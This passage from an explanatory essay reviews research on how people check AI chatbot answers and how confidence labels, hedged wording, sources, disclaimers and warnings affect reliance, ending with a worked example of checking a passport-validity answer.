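where k is the share of wrong answers that the user checks and d, as before, is the chance that a check catches an error. Suppose a user checks 30% of all answers, chosen at random, and each check catches 80% of errors. The user then catches 24 errors in every 100. If the user can sense which answers are doubtful and checks 60% of the wrong ones, the figure doubles to 48. It therefore matters which answers people check, as well as how many.

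### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues ran a YouGov survey of 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked its answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "some of the time" could describe someone who checks nine answers in ten or someone who looked something up once last month. Other replies suggest that many people are closer to the second. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with the statements that they assume an answer is accurate until something proves otherwise and that they check only when an answer seems obviously false.

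People most often checked answers by looking for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. They seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. When asked why they check, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and only 38.9% mentioned high stakes.

About 81% of respondents reported receiving at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. The other 19% may have asked easier questions or missed the errors, but a survey can't show which. Nearly all respondents (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

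For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation watched people in the United States and India use chatbots and asked them about their habits. They found that people tended to check an answer when it contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Both are good reasons under the rule for when checking is worth the effort, since doubt raises the estimated chance of an error and high stakes make an error more harmful.

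People can notice a contradiction only if they already know something about the subject. Some of the interviewees caught chatbots using old information, such as last year's football schedule, but they were already well informed about the topic. Someone who asks because they know nothing about the subject has little basis for spotting a wrong answer. People also don't suspect an error that fits what they expected to hear.

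Many interviewees also treated the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate. They looked at the names of the linked sites and assumed that the chatbot had summarised them correctly, though the audits of citations showed that this is often wrong. One American saw no need to check the sources because "you can always double check if you want to".

When interviewees did check, they most often compared the answers of two chatbots, which was one of the least common methods in the YouGov survey. CNTI's interviewees used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news, which may explain the difference. People may also describe their habits differently in a questionnaire than in front of their own screen.

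### What chat logs and browsing records show

Biswas and Lin studied chat records to see what people did instead of asking them. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers they could have checked. Very few of those answers included a web address.

The 28.7% could be too low an estimate of checking, because the records omit outside searches, or too high, because it includes users who only asked "are you sure?" The figure also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including the last one in each conversation, which may be the one the person acted on.

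An AI model sorted the replies into categories. A human reviewer checked a sample of the replies it had labelled as questioning or disputing an answer and agreed with about nine in ten of those labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Conversations also vary widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five checkable answers, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more than twice as likely to fall into this group as those about writing (14.0% against 5.2%). One likely reason is that faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, while the flaws in a dull or inaccurate paragraph are easier to miss.

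Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. When one appeared, people clicked on a source it cited in only about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits with an overview, compared with 16% without one.

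The 1% is a slight underestimate, since the researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview and collected the pages some weeks after the searches. Some people who clicked on an ordinary result may also have been checking the overview. Many searches, such as those for a shop's opening hours, hardly need checking. Still, these corrections would have to be very large to show that people habitually check the overviews.

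People's own accounts are very different. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* describes a survey by the research firm GWI in which half of daily AI search users said they clicked through to a cited source. The two figures may not conflict, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of visits. Someone who sees ten overviews a day and opens one source a week can truthfully say they click on sources, even though they do so for only 1.4% of the overviews they see. The same may be true of many of the 94.7% who told YouGov they sometimes check.

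The comparison between pages with and without overviews is also weak because Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of question, and those questions might need fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query, but an experiment is more convincing. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran one in early 2026 with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, PPC Land reports. They removed the overviews for a randomly chosen group of users. They write in ProMarket that an overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%.

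Not all of those missing clicks would have been checks, because without an overview a person often has to open a page just to get an answer. But the page also shows them who wrote it, when, and what else it says. An overview lets them get an answer without seeing any of this.

### Checking with a search engine at hand

To find out whether people catch errors, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. Participants earned ten pence for every question they got right. They could ask the chatbot more, search Google with a button or open any other page. A browser extension recorded the pages they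 visited.

Participants relied too much on the chatbot even though a search engine was one click away. After adjustment for other differences, the odds that a participant got a question right were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. That gap would have been much smaller if participants had caught most of the chatbot's errors.

Whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on the person rather than the question. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary web pages (those not produced by AI) for all six questions, 63 opened none, and 54 opened them for only some questions. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Some of the 115 may have checked with another AI system, but the gap between 115 and 54 suggests that people think they are more selective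 about checking than they are.

Participants were also poor at choosing which answers to check. After allowing for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, they were no more likely to open outside pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened ordinary pages somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so what they found on those pages may have influenced the rating.

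People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at outside pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot again. Trust may discourage checking, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end of the experiment, so participants who checked and found errors may have come to trust chatbots less. The chatbot's answers included working links, but those links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary pages that people visited.

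The table shows what went with getting a question right, once the researchers had allowed for the other factors.

| Participant | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted chatbots more | More accurate | Less accurate | No clear difference |
| Thought the question was harder for the chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate | Slightly less accurate |
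| Knew more about chatbots | No clear difference | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Opened more AI sources | More accurate | No clear difference | More accurate |
| Opened more ordinary web pages | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Trust helped people accept the chatbot's right answers but hurt them when it was wrong, so it made no clear difference overall. Knowing about chatbots was more useful. People who knew more about them didn't check answers more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found when they did check.

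Consulting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy overall, while web search did not. Yazan and colleagues therefore recommend verifying answers with other AI tools, but the evidence for this advice is fairly weak. The benefit was clear only when the chatbot was right, so a second AI may have confirmed correct answers without exposing wrong ones. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions where they used more sources than they usually did. People who consult several AI systems may simply be better at this sort of question.

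The choice of questions may help explain why web search failed. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which websites disagree, and they took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. For example, the chatbot might say that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, when Estonia gave it a legal basis. The researchers' preferred answer is 2009, when France recognised it as a basic right, but many websites give the earlier date, so someone searching for confirmation could easily find it. A search would probably help more with an airline's refund policy, which has one official page.

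The study's design may also make people look more careful than they are. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. Many others left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording the pages they opened.

The chatbot's tone also had an effect. About half the participants used a version that wrote cheerfully and with emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others. They didn't check its answers any less, and only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth when they explained their decisions.

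Huang and Hong found similar results in a small experiment with an older model, GPT-3.5. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, they asked 15 people to judge the model's answers to 30 true-or-false questions about Alzheimer's disease. Two of the answers were wrong. Participants judged the answers first without search results, then again with ten Google results beside them.

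With the search results, participants recognised about two more of the 28 right answers. But they also accepted an average of 1.47 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.00, a rise that just missed statistical significance. The average time per answer doubled from 39 seconds to 82, adding more than 20 minutes over the 30 questions. People who clicked through to more pages tended to judge better, while those who only skimmed the results were more inclined to accept wrong answers. With 15 participants and two wrong answers, these findings are tentative, but they suggest that a quick look at search results can reassure people about a false answer.

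### How careful people miss errors

Academic researchers ought to be good at checking AI answers, since evaluating sources is part of their job. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 of them think aloud while using AI tools for their own work, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The participants didn't know until afterwards that the study was about checking, so they had less reason to check more than usual.

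Several people put off checking until they needed to use the information in a paper or thesis. This saves effort, because much of what a chatbot produces is never used that way. But people may keep reasoning from a claim and forget that they never checked it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues worry that those who postpone checking may never do it.

Six participants noticed a mistake and accepted the answer anyway. One saw that the tool had written "GPT-4" when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and decided that the difference didn't matter for the task. That may well have been sensible, but an experiment that counted accepted errors would record it as overreliance.

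Other participants stopped checking too early. One had received inaccurate quotations before, so they looked up a quotation in the original paper and found its two halves in separate sentences. This satisfied them, and they didn't check the next two quotations. Under the earlier calculation, one successful check should raise confidence only slightly, and this check arguably wasn't successful, because the quotation had joined two separate sentences into one.

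The participants' knowledge of their subject affected what they checked, much as it did in the CNTI interviews. Those who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and looked into them. Some newcomers to a topic were more careful because they knew their own limits, but others accepted whatever sounded plausible. One participant came across an unfamiliar method, concluded that it was probably useful and moved on.

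Even when they decided to check, they ran into practical problems:

- Links led to missing pages or to the wrong ones.
- One participant asked the tool for sources three times and got invented references in a correct academic format.
- Another searched a paper for a phrase from the AI's summary and found nothing, because the tool had slightly changed the wording. The search worked only after the participant had shortened the phrase.
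- A third rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Here the participant believed the label and lost a source that might have been useful.

Answers could also look more relevant than they were. The tools often began by restating the question, which led participants to expect that the rest would address it. One participant asked for papers about storytelling in health research and got an opening paragraph about storytelling, followed by papers on something else. They reread their request, thinking they had made a mistake, before realising the answer had gone off topic.

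The sample is too small to show how common each problem is. Most participants also used GPT-4o or other tools of that period, and current systems probably invent fewer references. But even with a better model, people would still postpone checks and struggle to find a reworded claim in a long document.

### A month of help with the news

All of this evidence concerns people's ability to check at one point in time, but that ability might change as people get used to AI help. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. AI had generated the fake items.

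In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, and finally judged new items without help. Their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average during the discussions. But on the new items, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

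The 15.3-point decline is between two tests that participants took just after using the chatbot, one in the first session and one in the last. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it, not quite accurately, as a decline from before the study started. On the items that participants judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants may have been tired by the end of a 40-minute session, or they may have got out of the habit of thinking for themselves during the discussion and recovered before the next session.

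The study also had no comparison group that judged the same news without AI. Participants might have done worse anyway because they grew bored with the task over a month. The 15.3-point fall is imprecise, since the published statistics are compatible with anything from about 7 to 24 points. I take the study as a reason to look for a loss of skill, but not yet as proof of one.

Boredom seems unlikely to explain the whole decline, which was almost entirely in spotting fakes. Accuracy on real items barely changed, whereas bored participants who guessed at random should have got worse at both. Participants seem instead to have become more willing to believe what they saw. They also learned to depend on the chatbot, agreeing with it more often as the weeks went by. This was reasonable, because Rani and colleagues had removed the items it got wrong in advance, but it means the study doesn't show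 what participants would have done when the chatbot made a mistake.

About a quarter of the participants were sceptical at first but later said the chatbot had taught them to recognise false information. The group as a whole had not improved. Such confidence could make people less likely to check answers later, because those who think they can recognise an error have less reason to look for outside evidence.

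How the chatbot talked to people may matter. Participants did better on later fakes when it had asked them guiding questions, although their judgements during the discussion seemed slightly worse. But Rani and colleagues tested up to 21 kinds of conversational strategy, and this link was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), so it could easily be a coincidence.

If the loss of skill is real, it would affect what people choose to check, because they so often check only what looks wrong to them. Suppose a reader doubts 60 of every 100 false stories, looks up all 60 and recognizes 80% of those as false. The reader catches 48. If a month of AI help lowers the number they doubt from 60 to 45, they catch only 36, even though they are just as diligent and their sources are just as good. They could still truthfully say in a survey that they check everything that looks suspicious.

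## What helps users match their trust to a particular answer

People who check only the answers that look wrong to them need better signals of which answers to doubt. Companies and researchers have tried confidence percentages, hedged wording, links to sources, highlighted text and plain warnings. Such an aid is useful if it reduces the share of wrong answers people accept without reducing the share of right answers they accept. Making people more careful isn't enough, because a user who rejected every answer would never accept a wrong one but would gain nothing from the system.

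Let r be the share of right answers that a user accepts, w the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and a the system's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, the share of questions the user gets right is

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If the system is usually right, a small fall in r can do more damage than a large fall in w repairs.

### Confidence labels and percentages

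Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, all of whom wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact, though some found percentages vague because nobody explained where they came from. They disagreed about what confidence meant, and several switched between meanings during a single interview.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was right or wrong. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, a confidence message in a separate chat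 bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence shown affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and even wrong answers averaged above the midpoint of 3.

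The type of indicator made little difference. Users trusted confidence labels and source icons slightly more than percentages, but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. This makes sense, because a label is useful only while the user is still deciding whether to rely on the answer.

The experiment can't show whether labels help with that decision, because Warren and colleagues measured perceived accuracy and trust, not acceptance. They also put both high and low confidence labels on right and wrong answers, so the labels didn't indicate which answers were wrong. If every right answer had been labeled high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the gap between their ratings would probably have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15, which is a small improvement for a perfect signal.

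### Hedging in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
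| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences, such as the one between "I'm sure it's" (88%) and "I am sure it's" (84%), therefore mean little. But the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be noise.

Warren and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on AI search for medical information. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed users' trust and reliance, and the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. Both studies used systems that are now old, and people may have become used to hedging since then.

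Hedging passes the test only if most of the hedged answers are wrong. Suppose people accept 4% of answers that begin "I'm not sure", 68% of those that begin with the neutral "I would answer" and 88% of those that begin "I'm sure". The flagging system from the first section gives 1,000 answers and flags 150 as doubtful, and 90 of those 150 are wrong.

| Wording | Right answers accepted, of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 |
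|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording for every answer | 612 | 68 |
| "I'm not sure" on the 150 flagged answers, "I'm sure" on the rest | 742 | 12 |
| "I'm not sure" on 150 random answers, "I'm sure" on the rest | 679 | 75 |

With well-placed hedges, people accept more right answers and far fewer wrong ones. With random hedges, they accept about 75% of both.

Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence is a better guide to their errors than their ordinary explanations are. The obvious remedy is to make the wording of explanations match that confidence. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations written this way narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Developers are in the best position to make this change. A user who asks a chatbot to hedge more may get more hedges, but not in the right places.

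### Sources, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves, and they didn't learn which answers were right.

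The first two columns of figures below are the published results. The last two are estimates, calculated with the formula above, of how many questions people would get right with systems of different accuracy if people behaved the same way with each system.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Questions right if the system is 50% accurate | Questions right if it is 90% accurate |
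|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 52% | 74% |

Without any aid, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Showing sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by six. Explanations alone raised acceptance of both. With a 90% accurate system, however, people would get the most questions right with explanations and sources together, because they would accept more of its many right answers. Sources alone would still be better when a wrong answer could badly harm the user.

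Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where links appeared. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. This difference may exist because the people who opened sources were more careful. Even so, they were still wrong more often than right, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links might help less in ordinary use, where citations often fail to support the claim.

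Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that could alert a reader to the error. For example, Theta generated the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

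Looking for contradictions takes almost no effort, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that contradicted itself. The finding is also based on only three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a harmless contradiction.

In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, first in their own way and then with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same final answer both times. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Further conversation with the same chatbot therefore raised people's confidence more often than it corrected their answers.

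Checking sources seemed to help more. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT had given them a wrong answer, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One participant had accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then found from the sources that it had the size of the board wrong. The study was too small to prove that checking sources led to the correct answers.

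### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three aids that don't require the user to open anything in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was good about as often as it was bad.

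One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with pink and red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an argument for an answer, but had to work out for themselves which answer it supported. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

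| Form of advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer moved both figures in the desired direction, and the evidence for it is weak because neither change was clearly significant on its own. The ratio between the two figures did improve significantly (p = 0.04), but with three aids and two tasks, one such result could easily be due to chance. None of the aids improved that ratio on the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

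Highlighting and withheld answers made people more cautious about all advice. If the advice were right in 90 of every 100 disagreements and people behaved as they did on the logic questions, highlighting would make them reject about 13 more right answers and about two more wrong ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The fall in acceptance of right advice was not statistically significant, so the true number of additional right answers rejected could be lower.

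Highlighting may have failed partly because a word can be improbable without the claim being doubtful. A model may split its probability between two good ways to phrase a true statement, yet assign high probability to the words of a false one. Bo and colleagues didn't tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words.

The drawback of withholding the answer was clearer in the jar task, where participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was good and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. Participants also spent much longer on the advice.

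Feeling more confident is also an unreliable sign that a user has judged an answer correctly. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A general warning is the easiest aid for a company to add, but experiments on whether it works have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found some benefit. Their participants played doctors and sorted images of tissue by which of two colours covered more of the picture. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours.

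The table compares errors on those images with errors on the ten images that had the opposite mix, where the AI was right. I averaged the published figures for two versions of the second experiment.

| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on the opposite mix, when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
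| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None about errors | About 30% | 6% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | None about errors | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 4% | 13% (no advice) |

In the first two experiments, with 175 and 198 participants, warnings reduced people's errors when the AI was wrong and had little effect on their errors when it was right. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that companies should emphasise a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. That goes a little too far, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wordings was not statistically significant.

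In the third experiment, with 243 people, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Most people could classify the critical images correctly without help, but people with AI help made about eight times as many errors on them as people working alone, whether or not they had been warned.

People also kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. Those who had received no warning misclassified 24% of the same kind of image, those who had been warned misclassified 15%, and those who had never had AI help misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute think the warning limited this effect, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had AI help. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this benefit is weak.

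*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) found no benefit from telling people to be sceptical. In four versions of an experiment, 131 people sorted either abstract shapes or real and AI-generated pictures. They first worked alone, then repeated the task on another day with simulated AI advice. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in stages to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

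One group read that the AI was very good but might make some errors. The other group read the same, and also that people can often sense such errors, so they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The cautioned group accepted 44.2% of wrong advice and 85.1% of right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. After adjusting for how well each person had done alone, the study found that the cautioned group gained slightly less from right advice and had no clear protection from wrong advice. The instruction therefore did slight harm overall, though it appeared to help in one of the four versions.

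Peters and Scharlau's abstract almost certainly misstates how trust changed. It says that trust rose and distrust fell as the advice got worse, but their results section, discussion and conclusion report the reverse, as does a summary by TRR 318, the Paderborn research programme behind the study. The signs in the published statistical tables, read literally, fit the abstract. However, the written results explicitly state that participants reported less trust after the errors, as the researchers had predicted.

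Participants' trust fell noticeably only when accuracy dropped below 75%. Their trust stayed low after the advice improved, even though they then benefited from it as much as they had at the start. Their stated trust was therefore a poor guide to how they used the system.

The two teams' results may differ because Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants read nothing about errors, while everyone in the Paderborn study read that errors were possible. The tasks also differed. People who look again at a tissue image can usually find the right answer, but they may still be fooled by a convincing fake photograph. A warning may work by making people look again, which helps only if they can then see the mistake. An experiment could test this by giving the same warning in an easy task and a hard one.

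Across the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising, and in three kinds of task they helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately. This makes sense, because only a specific warning helps users identify which answers to check.

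### A procedure for users

Users can apply what these experiments suggest about checking answers, even though they can't redesign a chatbot's labels or explanations. The procedure below has four steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

| Step | What the user does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view first | Notes their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before reading the chatbot's | Inferred. Bo and colleagues had every participant do this, so their experiment doesn't show its effect. |
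| Weigh the stakes | Asks what it would cost to act on the answer if it were wrong | Inferred from the rule for when a check pays |
| Check the claim that matters most | Looks it up in an independent source | Partly tested. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the choice of a single claim is inferred. |
| Keep a record by type of task | Notes which answers passed a check and what was wrong with the others | Partly tested. Feedback and descriptions of a system's weaknesses improved reliance, but the use of a personal record is inferred. |

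**Forming a view first** lets the user notice when the chatbot disagrees with them. Someone who reads the answer first may find it so plausible that they never realize they would have said something else. "I don't know" also works as a first view, and writing it down may help the user remember later that their confidence came entirely from the chatbot. But people may cling to their first view. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who disagreed with correct advice rejected it about a third of the time, even when it came in plain form. Disagreement is therefore a reason to check the answer before rejecting it.

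The stakes determine whether an answer is worth checking, but not whether it is true. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics, but they were no better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones. A patient who is more doubtful about health advice may reject good advice along with bad, unless they check it, for example by looking up the dose.

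Users can check the claim that matters most, which is the one that would change their decision if it were false. This is usually quicker than checking the whole answer, and a long answer may contain only one such claim. The best source is the one with authority over the fact, such as the airline for its refund policy or the official leaflet for a drug's dose. A web search may not settle the question if websites disagree, as participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues found. It also helps to find the sentence in the source that supports the claim.

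A record of past checks helps the user judge how likely the next answer is to be wrong. It should separate types of task, because a chatbot that is good at grammar may be bad at train times. Measuring accuracy takes many entries, since after ten checks without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. Notes about the kind of mistake, such as outdated prices or altered quotations, can be useful much sooner.

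A user who checks only suspicious answers will collect a record that makes the chatbot look less accurate than it is. Occasionally checking an answer that seems fine helps correct this. The record also becomes less reliable when the company replaces the model.

### The procedure applied to a travel question

Suppose Nadia is planning a trip abroad and has four months left on her passport. Before she asks a chatbot, she is 60% sure that the country requires six months and won't accept her passport. The chatbot replies that a passport has to be valid only for the length of the stay. It links to a travel blog and adds some advice about what to pack.

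Nadia has checked 20 of the chatbot's earlier answers about travel rules, and 18 were right. If she had no view of her own, she could put the chance that this answer is right at about 90%. But she had given the chatbot's answer only a 40% chance before she read it. If her guess and the chatbot's errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

If she had guessed the chatbot's answer with 60% confidence, the chance that it was correct would have been about 93%. Her disagreement doubles the chance of an error, from about 7% to 14%.

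A traveler will lose $2,000 if an AI system gives her the wrong rule and the airline refuses to let her board. The answer has a 14% chance of being wrong. Looking up the rule takes time worth $5 to her and would catch an error 90% of the time. Checking therefore saves her about $250 on average (0.14 × 0.9 × $2,000), far more than her time is worth. Bad packing advice might cost her $20 for an umbrella. Even if that advice has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking it would save her only $1.80 on average, so she accepts it without checking.

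She ignores the blog and checks the destination government's website, where she finds that her passport must be valid for six months from the date of arrival, so she renews it. If the website had confirmed the chatbot's answer, she would have travelled on her current passport and saved the renewal fee. If she had simply distrusted chatbots in general, she might have paid the fee either way.

Finally, she adds the result to her record, which now shows 18 right answers out of 21, or 86%. She writes "wrong about passport validity" beside it so she knows which claim to look up first the next time she asks about entry rules.
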